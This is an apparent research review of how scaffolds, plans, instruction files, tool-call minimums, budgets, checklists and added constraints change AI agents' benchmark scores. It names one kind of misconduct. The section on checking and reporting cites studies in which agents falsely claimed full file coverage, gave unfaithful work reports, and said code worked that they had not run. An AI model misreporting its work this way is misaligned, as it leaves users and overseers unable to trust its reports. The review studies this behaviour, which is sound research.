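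*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested both scaffolds with newer models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 19.3% with BasicAgent and 20.6% with IterativeAgent, and GLM-5 scored 22.6% and 22.4%. IterativeAgent cost about four times as much as BasicAgent for Gemini and 11 times as much for GLM-5. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the runs used a different judge and graphics processor and allowed 24 hours per paper.

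The small differences suggest that these two models gained little from being unable to stop. They do not show that the scaffolds were equivalent, since Gemini's score fell from 24.5% to 3.1% on one paper and rose from 20.9% to 45.1% on another. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a full evaluation cost about $832 to grade, which limited repeat runs. Chen and colleagues also built a system in which specialised agents share plans, logs and results through files. It scored 30.5% with Gemini and 33.7% with GLM-5, at a lower cost than IterativeAgent. They conclude that extra rounds of work help only if the agent keeps and reuses what it learned in earlier rounds.

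### Plans written into the prompt

Many coding scaffolds recommend a fixed workflow. SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, prompts the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) varied this plan across 21,120 runs with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The main experiments used 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The scaffold did not enforce the plan, so the models could ignore it.

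The researchers measured compliance as

PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of prescribed phases that appear in the run, order is the share that first appear in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits skips two of the four phases. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is about 0.63. The formula does not account for whether the patch works.

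Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small dropped only slightly, because they followed much of the workflow even without the plan. The DeepSeek models dropped more, especially R1, even though R1 had followed the plan least closely. A plan can therefore help a model that does not fully follow it.

Compliance was also an unreliable sign of success. Devstral-small and R1 complied more on the problems they solved, but GPT-5 mini complied slightly less on the ones it solved, though that difference was not statistically significant. It often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. A benchmark that gave credit for compliance would have marked it down for taking a sensible shortcut.

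Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when they removed the validation phase, which it had used to catch and correct bad patches. R1's losses are harder to interpret because much of its apparent response to a different plan was a failure of tool-call syntax. R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs when the plan omitted the reproduction phase, and in 413 when the plan asked for a summary of the changes before submission, which should not affect the repair.

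Other changes had smaller effects. Moving the reproduction test after the patch raised DeepSeek-V3's total from 191 solved problems to 196, but the difference disappeared on problems with stable results across repeated runs. Devstral-small usually still wrote the test first, despite the new order. Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved all four models' success rates.

The standard plan also prevented some solutions. After accounting for variation between runs, each model solved between 4 and 16 problems only when working without the plan. In these cases, the model following the plan typically wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and patched the bug correctly. The researchers warn that the models may have remembered some of these fixes from their training data, so success without the plan is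 not always evidence of better reasoning.

Evidence from other tasks gives little support to a general rule that agents should plan first. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared direct planning with prompts such as Plan-and-Solve, which first asks for a sketch of four to ten subgoals. None of these prompts differed significantly from the direct prompt after correction for multiple comparisons. In *DeliveryBench* (2025), where agents run a simulated delivery business, explicit planning raised net profit for GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned more when it planned, but its expenses rose even more, so its net profit fell.

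### Repository instruction files

Developers can also give coding agents standing instructions in a file stored with the code, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files describe the project and list the tools, tests and conventions to use. Researchers can use them to directly compare whether an agent follows instructions with whether it solves the task.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four models, each in its developer's scaffold: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. The study used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 from less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked with no instruction file, with one written by a language model, or, on the 138 tasks, with the project developers' file.

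The agents generally followed the files, but this did not significantly change how many tasks they solved. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more code. Model-written files lowered success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be chance, although developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones. Model-written files also raised costs by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks.

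*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed the hidden tests in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with the whole file in its prompt. The corresponding rates for Codex with GPT-5.5 were 58.8% and 56.9%. The study cannot rule out a useful improvement, because its 288 runs covered only 17 tasks and a simulation showed that this design would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. Khatri also found that in runs that narrowly failed, the agents usually lacked implementation skill, such as choosing the right design, rather than facts that a file could have supplied.

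Studies disagree about whether these files make agents more efficient. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that a file reduced average completion time from 163 seconds to 130 and output tokens by about 20%, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. The files' contents may explain part of the disagreement. In Khatri's study, one project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that file in its prompt, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result covers only five tasks, but it shows how a specific warning can save the kind of work that a general request for more testing adds.

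### Whether current models still stop early

Some current models work until the deadline, while others still stop well before it. The best evidence comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026), which gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks have no pass mark, so agents must decide when to stop. In 91% of runs, the agent made its final submission before time ran out.

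| Model | Share of time used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 12.4% |
| Inkling | 8% | 1.1% |

The leading companies' models show the reverse of the pattern in PaperBench, where OpenAI's models tended to quit and Claude kept working. Fable 5.2 scored highest while leaving 14% of its time unused, so using more time does not guarantee a better score.

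Cole and colleagues then reran six models with time limits as short as 1/128 of the original. The two GPT models used nearly all of every limit. Fable 5.2 always used 82% to 88% and Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%, so the Claude models seemed to plan around the stated limit rather than the needs of the task. Which model scored higher depended on the limit, as it had depended on the scaffold in PaperBench. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the original, but the two tied at a quarter and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

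The stated time limit can affect the score even if no run reaches it. When the prompt gave Opus 5.5 eight hours instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points on an aircraft design task and 7.1 points on storm-surge forecasting. No run in either condition reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, so the difference came from how Opus paced itself. But GLM-5.3 worked for the same time and scored the same on the aircraft task whether its prompt gave it eight hours or sixteen.

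Forcing agents to keep working after they finish may now bring little benefit. On two OWE-Bench tasks, adding an hour to completed full-length runs raised the score by only half a point, which could be due to chance. On the aircraft task, some agents worked past their best design and submitted a worse one. These results are consistent with the small difference between the PaperBench scaffolds in 2026, but two tasks are too few to show that early stopping no longer lowers scores.

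*Compiled Agency* (2026) had coding agents develop programs that play games, without giving them a budget, and found that the best predictor of how long an agent worked was which model it used. The scaffold matters too. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex took fewer turns per simulated day and performed worse than they did in a minimal scaffold.

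Agents can also work for a long time without finishing. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents ran out of time in 79% of the unresolved runs, while early exits were much less common. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which extends paper reproduction to other sciences, GPT-6 Astra worked for about six hours and 349 turns per task. It earned 59.1% partial credit but passed the threshold for full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks.

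Agents can also continue for too long. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark of device control, compared two ways of counting success after ten turns. The first counted a success only if the agent had chosen to end the run by then. The second stopped every run at turn ten and checked whether the actions so far would achieve the goal. Across five models, success rates were 19 to 45 percentage points higher with the second method, because many agents had already done enough but kept going. A benchmark with a ten-turn limit would therefore score these agents very differently depending on whether it required them to declare that they had finished.

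## Minimum numbers of tool calls

A benchmark can also require a minimum number of tool calls to prevent shallow work. The minimum may apply to the whole run, such as five searches before an answer, or to each turn, such as three searches at once. A *tool budget*, by contrast, is a maximum. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) allowed three research agents up to 15 calls per query, so an agent that needed only four could stop there, whereas a minimum of 15 would have required it to continue.

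Designers who set minimums worry that an agent making few searches has guessed or relied on memory. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific search, GPT-5.1-search averaged fewer than two searches per question and did poorly, while agents that searched more did better. The paper concludes that scientific assistance requires repeated searching. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) uses the number of searches as its main measure of a question's difficulty.

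### Why call counts and accuracy are correlated

*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) tested 12 agents on 203 research tasks from everyday life and work. The rank correlation between an agent's average number of steps and its score was 0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol took 86 steps per task and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 took 11 and scored 37.1%. More steps did not always go with a higher score, since Hy3 took 31 and scored 38.9%, while Kimi-K3 took 19 and scored 45.8%. These are also different models, and a stronger model may both search longer and make better use of what it finds. Wang and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of extra searches.

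Another group of agents showed the opposite correlation. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six open models on a fixed-document version of BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. The rank correlation between search turns and accuracy was −0.77. When agents disagreed on a question, those with the right answer had made 14 fewer searches on average. Liu and Zhu think long searches are at least partly a result of failure, because an agent that has not found the answer keeps looking.

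Question difficulty also affects both the number of calls and accuracy. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 35 calls in its correct runs on BrowseComp and 61 in its correct runs on a harder set of questions, while its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 10.0%. Pooling the two sets could make it look as if extra calls cause wrong answers.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks, is another possible common cause of more tool calls and higher scores. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) raised o4-mini's effort from low to high. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, while its cost per correct response, counting both tokens and searches, nearly tripled. They suggest that deeper reasoning may encourage unnecessary searching. A high-effort run could therefore have more calls and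 a better score even if the extra calls did not improve the score.

### The Wide and Deep study

Measuring the effect of a minimum requires keeping the model and questions the same. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent called Wide and Deep, which could search the web and extract information from pages. Before each turn, the scaffold inserted a message telling the model to make at least m and at most m + 1 tool calls if it needed to make any. The scaffold ran these calls in parallel and returned the results together. No code enforced the rule, but the average number of calls per turn was close to the number requested. The model followed the rule less reliably when it was in the system prompt.

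The model could still answer at any turn, so the minimum applied to each turn rather than to the whole run. The researchers also varied the maximum number of turns, after which the model had to answer. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy on the first 100 BrowseComp questions at medium reasoning effort. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.

| Minimum calls per turn (m) | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns | 150 turns |
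|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| 2 | 45% | 62% | 63% | 68% | 66% |
| 3 | 48% | 68% | 66% | 68% | 73% |
| 5 | 53% | 65% | 64% | 60% | – |
| 8 | 56% | 67% | 65% | 63% | – |

With a limit of 10 turns, accuracy rose with each increase in calls per turn, from one to eight. With a limit of 100 turns, accuracy was 66% at one call per turn, 68% at three and 63% at eight. Few runs can have needed all 100 turns, since the average run took 46 turns at one call per turn, 24 at three and 15 at eight.

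The minimum saved time and money because the model reasoned once for each batch of calls and the tools ran at the same time. With single calls, the agent reached 66% at a cost of $102.50 per 100 questions and took about 25 minutes per question. With three calls per turn, it reached 68% for $65.70 and took about 15 minutes.

Two open models gained little accuracy from a minimum of three tool calls per turn. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 38% to 39% and Qwen3-235B from 8% to 11%, small differences that could be due to chance. Qwen3-235B's average run also grew from 18.5 turns to 52.1. If it met the minimum, it made about eight times as many calls and answered three more questions correctly.

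### Sampling error with 100 questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 66% on 100 questions, this is √(0.66 × 0.34/100), or about 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 57% to 75%.

If two scores come from separate samples of questions, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For the rise from 44% to 56% with 10 turns, this is 7.0 points, so the 12-point gain is 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The largest gain from a minimum under any one turn limit, from 55% to 68% with 25 turns, is also below the threshold, at 1.9 standard errors. At 100 turns, the scores for three and eight calls per turn each differ from the score for one call by less than half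 a standard error. By this calculation, none of the higher minimums is significantly better than single calls under the same turn limit. The effect of allowing more turns is significant, since the rise from 44% to 66% with single calls is 3.2 standard errors.

However, every condition used the same 100 questions. A question that is hard under one condition is usually hard under the other, so comparing the results question by question removes much of the variation. Suppose the agent gets b questions right only with the higher minimum and c right only without it. Then

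difference = (b − c)/n, and its standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

A 12-point gain on 100 questions means that b − c = 12. The gain passes the threshold if changing the minimum altered the result on no more than 38 questions (b + c ≤ 38). For example, it passes if b is 20 and c is 8, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points, but not if b is 32 and c is 20, which gives a standard error of 7.1 points.

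Lin and colleagues do not give these counts, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one score. If that holds here, the gain with 10 turns is 2.4 standard errors and the gain with 25 turns is 2.7. Both gains are probably real, although the gain with 25 turns may be exaggerated because it is the best result from four minimums. The differences from single calls at 100 turns are still well within what chance could produce.

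The results also vary between runs on the same questions. With three calls per turn, accuracy was 68% with a limit of 100 turns and 73% with a limit of 150, but the average run shortened from 23.8 turns to 21.0. Extra turns are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, and a five-point difference may be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with parallel calls on all of BrowseComp. It scored 62.2%, compared with OpenAI's published 54.9% for GPT-5 at high effort. The larger sample makes the score more precise, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of requiring a minimum number of calls, because the two results came from different set-ups and the researchers report no single-call run on the full benchmark.

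### Varying the minimum during a run

The best number of calls may change as the work progresses. Lin and colleagues tested this with the same 100 questions.

| Schedule | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| One call throughout | 66% | 45.7 |
| Three calls throughout | 68% | 23.8 |
| Ascending: one for 25 turns, two for 25, then three | 63% | 36.5 |
| Descending: three for 25 turns, two for 25, then one | 74% | 23.5 |
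| Automatic: the model picks one to four each turn | 72% | 26.6 |

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence for exploring widely first and narrowing later. But the descending schedule is the same as the constant three-call schedule for the first 25 turns, and the average run in both conditions ended before then. The six-point difference must come from the longer runs or from chance. They also conclude that the model cannot choose the best number by itself, but the automatic schedule was only two questions behind the descending one.

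### Extra evidence and obedience

BrowseComp grades only the final answer, so the minimum number of tool calls can raise the score only by changing how the model reaches its answer. The extra calls may give the model more evidence, or the message may change how the model searches, since it also includes the instruction to "gather information extensively".

Comparing conditions with similar total calls helps separate these effects. Each condition's total is roughly its average number of turns times the minimum number of calls per turn.

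| Condition | Approximate calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One per turn, limit of 10 turns | 10 | 44% |
| Eight per turn, limit of 10 turns | 80 | 56% |
| Five per turn, limit of 10 turns | 46 | 53% |
| One per turn, limit of 100 turns | 46 | 66% |
| Three per turn, limit of 25 turns | 48 | 68% |

The agent made about eight times as many calls with 10 turns, so the gain most likely came from extra evidence. At about 46 to 48 total calls, minimums of one and three calls per turn gave nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the higher minimum had little effect beyond increasing the number of calls. A minimum of five did worse with a similar total, probably because the agent had fewer chances to use one result to choose the next search. These figures are averages over runs in which the model decided when to stop, so they are only a rough guide.

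Obeying a minimum can still affect a model's ranking. Under a 10-turn limit, a model that obeys a minimum of eight calls per turn makes about 80 calls, while an equally capable model that ignores it may make 10. The first will probably score higher because obeying the instruction gave it more evidence. Raising the turn limit would let the second model catch up. To measure the effect of specifying a minimum, an evaluator could also ask for extensive research in a control prompt without specifying a number of calls.

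### Redundant and forced calls

A model can make the minimum number of tool calls without finding any new information. If it is told to make three searches about who runs Worth School, it could search for "Worth School headmaster", "Worth School head teacher" and "head of Worth School" and get the same page each time. It could also open one page three times or look up a fact it already has. A scaffold that only counts calls would record full compliance.

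Some redundant tool calls are useful. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a tool failed to read a document about tuition at Virginia Tech, and the model that summarised pages for the agent invented an answer. The single-call agent accepted it. The parallel agent had requested the information several times and received inconsistent answers, so it searched again and found the right figure. The researchers picked this case by hand, so it doesn't show how often repeated calls help.

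Counting new evidence is more informative than counting calls. Liu and Zhu divided each run into episodes, each made up of a search and any page visits before the next search. Even with no minimum number of calls, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes, depending on the agent, found no new relevant document. Near-identical consecutive queries made up at most 5% of any agent's searches, so a filter for repeated wording would miss most of the unproductive searches.

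When code enforces extra tool calls, the result doesn't depend on whether the agent obeys an instruction to make them. Li and Zhao (2026) tested such a rule in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, using 540 questions that each asked the agent to identify one scientific paper. After a search, the agent had to look inside at least one unread paper from the results before it could search again or answer. If it tried to skip this step, the scaffold searched inside the highest-ranked unread paper instead. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, made 27.4% more within-paper searches with the rule than without it, but it answered 133 questions correctly in both conditions. It got 60 questions right only with the rule and 60 only without it.

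Only 22 of the 1,720 forced calls (1.3%) looked inside the correct paper, compared with 11% of the calls the agent chose itself. The scaffold forced a call only when the agent had declined to read anything, so these calls often went to papers the agent may already have judged unpromising. Each forced call also used up a turn, and the number of runs that hit the turn limit rose from 36 to 66.

The equal scores do not prove that the rule had no effect, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.1 to +4.1 points. Li and Zhao ran each condition only once, so they cannot tell how many of the 120 changed results came from the rule rather than from ordinary variation between runs.

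### Tool budgets and excessive search

Raising the maximum number of tool calls allows an agent to make more calls but doesn't require it to. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, since overtaken by newer models, on BrowseComp with different budgets. With 10 calls allowed per tool, it made 7.9 searches per question and scored 10.3%. With 100 allowed, it made only 14.2 searches per question and scored 12.6%. It often stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

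The researchers then showed the model how much of its budget remained after each tool result. Its score rose to 14.6% with the budget of 100, and it scored 12.8% with a budget of only 10. The model also received advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, which may explain part of the gain. In another test, the scaffold prompted the model after each proposed answer to use its remaining budget to explore more sources. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off.

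Extra searching can also make an agent less willing to admit that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. As the researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, while it declined fewer and fewer of the unanswerable ones. The study set only maximums, but a required minimum would make an agent search even after it had recognised that a question had no answer. This harm would not show up in scores on a benchmark where every question has an answer.

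## Verification checklists and added instructions

Some scaffolds and benchmarks include instructions for the agent to check its work before it submits. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, includes a typical checklist. Before the assistant declares success, it must re-read every file it changed, compare each of the user's requirements with what it delivered, and delete its temporary files. It must then list the temporary folder's contents to confirm that the files are gone.

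When an agent checks its work by rerunning the code, reopening a source or listing a folder, it produces new evidence that could reveal a mistake. But an agent can also write that it has verified a date without reopening any page, and some scorers give credit for the claim alone. Listing a folder leaves a record among the tool calls, but comparing the requirements with the result may leave no record except the agent's claim.

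### Checking and reporting a check

In September 2026, agents' reports of their own work were often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. The prompt asked the agent to report what its review had covered. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

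In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the unread files in another 27.5%. Every model was misleading in more than half of its incomplete reviews.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, partly because many of these runs came from a proof-checking task with harder defects. An honest report therefore doesn't show that the review was thorough. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

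An added instruction improved the agents' coverage more than their disclosure of gaps. When Smyth and colleagues told six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, more runs covered every file. But the agents still did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model. The researchers designed the tasks to require extensive reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

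False reports are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support.

In many of their cases, the agent had run a check, but the check established less than the agent reported. One agent kept only the summary line of a code checker's output, which gave the number of files checked, and reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin by itself with a simulated client and told the user that it would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both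 development examples, although the final file differed from every version it had run.

An agent can also dismiss what a check reveals. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in one scaffold. In three of them, the agent noticed a discrepancy while checking its work but blamed it on something else, such as a fault in its own test, and stopped. These checks would still have counted as complete on a checklist.

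### Constraints taken from the model's own answer

Added instructions may also affect how well a model does the task itself. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested whether instructions reduce accuracy even when the model has shown that it can satisfy them. They first ran the model on questions without added constraints and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then extracted five constraints from each correct answer, one each for length, keywords, method, style and structure, added them to the question and ran the model again. For example, if the correct answer was 20 sentences long and never used the word "metal", the new prompt might require at least 18 sentences and forbid that word.

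The result is a measure called SustainScore:

SustainScore(M) = average of J(M(x + C)) over all tasks x in X.

Here X is the set of tasks that model M solved without constraints, C is the set of constraints taken from M's correct answer to a task x in X, and M(x + C) is M's answer when the prompt includes those constraints. J is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A score of 90% means M solved 90% of the tasks again with the constraints added. Breaking a constraint lowers the score only if it also makes the answer wrong.

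The study, from January 2026, covered 21 models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The multi-hop questions require the model to combine several facts.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3% | 73.9% | 78.1% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3% | 65.6% | 61.6% |

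Ordinary accuracy does not predict these scores well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini both solved 77.1% of the coding tasks without constraints, but GPT-4.1 mini solved only about half of the same tasks again once constraints were added.

Some of the failures were mistakes in reasoning. In one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122. In the verification section of its answer, it confirmed the relationships between the three numbers but did not redo the sum, and concluded that the calculations were accurate.

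Other failures came from a conflict between a constraint and the grader. One coding task specified a function's name, and an added constraint required function or variable names to include the word "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct code but put the word in the function's name, so a test that called the function by its original name would fail. The model could have satisfied both instructions by renaming a variable instead.

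Models can follow the constraints and still fail the task. In a separate test on mathematics, Qi and colleagues required answers to include between 1 and 16 keywords. Across eight models, answers satisfied the keyword constraints more than 94% of the time on average, but the average SustainScore was 84%. Most of the decline came with the first five keywords.

### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

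SustainScore can fall below 100% even if the constraints have no effect, because the tasks a model solved once include some that it solved by luck. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 tasks and has an even chance of solving each of the other 40. It solves about 80 on the first run. If it tries those 80 again with no constraints, it solves about 70 of them, or 87.5%. It would also solve about 10 of the 20 tasks it had failed, which SustainScore doesn't count, so its accuracy on all 100 would still be about 80%.

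Qi and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token. An identical prompt then gives nearly the same answer each time, but a harmless rewording can still change the answer.

A study that reran every task shows how misleading the selection can be. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, first with a standard prompt, then with an added instruction either to write new test files or not to write any. The last column gives the share of originally solved tasks that the model solved again, which is equivalent to SustainScore.

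| Model | Added instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Solved again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | 94.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | 81.0% |

GPT-5.2 lost 27 tasks and gained 27 others, so its total did not change, but a score based only on the tasks it had solved before would show a loss of 7.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking failed 56 tasks that it had solved before, but its total fell by only 13. None of the four changes in the total was statistically significant.

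Qi and colleagues reworded each mathematics question to match the length of the version with constraints, without adding any requirement. This control helps separate the effect of the constraints from the effect of any change to the prompt. Fan's prose control for JSON prompts has much the same purpose.

Of the about 859 questions Qwen3-32B had originally solved, it solved 95.5% again with the longer prompt and 91.3% with the constraints. The constraints therefore account for about 4 of the roughly 9 points it lost, and rewording or chance accounts for the rest. With that many questions, a gap of 4 points is unlikely to be chance. The six models in this control lost an average of 10.6 points, of which the constraints account for 5.2. The loss from the longer prompt is about half of the total, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible.

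The rewording control included only mathematics and none of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 3.3 points in mathematics, but five of the six models in the control lost more than that from rewording alone, so its loss is not evidence that the constraints did harm. Its 15-point loss on multi-hop questions is larger but also hard to interpret, because it answered only 45.1% correctly without constraints, and many of those correct answers may have been borderline. The study gives good evidence of a modest loss in weaker models on mathematics, but the size of the effect in stronger models or on other tasks is unknown.

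The smaller models' average SustainScore also varied with the type of constraint. With only one constraint added, it was about 77% for a length or keyword constraint, 84.1% for a required method and 85.0% for a required structure. A required method is the closest of these to a benchmark's prescribed procedure. But each method came from the model's own solution, and a method chosen by a benchmark designer could suit the model less well.

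### Rubric-guided verification

Checking can raise accuracy when it sends the agent back to its sources. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepVerifier, a system for agents that research questions on the web. To learn how such agents fail, two annotators first compared an agent's failed runs with human solutions and recorded 555 errors. The most common were in finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or searching too generally. The researchers sorted the errors into 13 types, which became DeepVerifier's rubric.

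DeepVerifier checks an answer in three stages. One agent summarises the run, matches suspicious steps to the known types of error and writes up to three follow-up questions, such as whether a page supports a claim. Another agent searches the web for the answers. A judge then rates the original answer from 1 to 4. If the rating is 1 or 2, the research agent receives feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

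Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since surpassed by newer models, started at about 52% accuracy on the 165 questions of GAIA, a test of general assistants. Its accuracy rose to 60.1% after four rounds and ended at about 59%. The gain peaked at 12 points on questions that required web browsing but never exceeded 3 points on the rest, which involved files and reasoning. GPT-4.1 improved from 29.5% to 32.5% at best, a difference of about five questions, which could be due to chance.

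Wan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Their percentages correspond to 90 answers, 42 of them wrong.

| Version | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| No follow-up research | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |
| Research without targeted questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |

Without follow-up research, the judge relied on the agent's account of the run and caught only 14% of the wrong answers, mostly obvious failures. When the verifier could search but had no targeted questions, it tended to redo the whole task and repeat the original mistakes.

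The full system also rejected about a fifth of the right answers, and the agent sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Early rounds corrected more answers than they spoiled, but corrections soon became rarer while new mistakes continued, so accuracy peaked after a few rounds. The gain also includes the benefit of extra attempts and research. To isolate the rubric's effect, an evaluator would have to give another agent the same number of attempts and searches but no rubric.

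A list of known errors can also help a model check work reports. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their categories of false claims and had it compare each claim in a report with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they asked the same model only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The categories may not explain the whole improvement, because only the first set of instructions required a judgment on each claim.

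### Scientific constraints and exact form

Scientific tasks often come with rules about units, precision or method. In *SciMIF* (August 2026), Shen, Zheng and colleagues added such rules to questions in chemistry, geography, biology, materials science and physics, and checked that the correct answers stayed the same. Every model they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a correct answer that also followed all the rules on fewer than 30% of the 2,527 questions.

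About 20% of the answers were correct but broke at least one constraint. A scorer that requires both correctness and compliance with the constraints would group these with wrong answers. For several models, more than 30% of answers followed every constraint but were wrong.

GPT-5.2 satisfied 95.9% of the constraints on method and 94.2% of those on step order, but only 68.6% of those on the number of items and 51.3% of those on letters, such as using only capitals. A benchmark that combines these constraints in one compliance score could therefore give a lower score to a model that followed the scientific procedure correctly. Determining whether the constraints caused any wrong answers would require testing the model on the same questions without them.

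Training models to follow constraints may have a different effect from adding constraints to a prompt. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciIF*, trained models on scientific questions with explicit constraints and found that they became both more accurate and more compliant. These models learned to work within scientific rules, so the result is compatible with a loss of accuracy when a prompt adds arbitrary rules.

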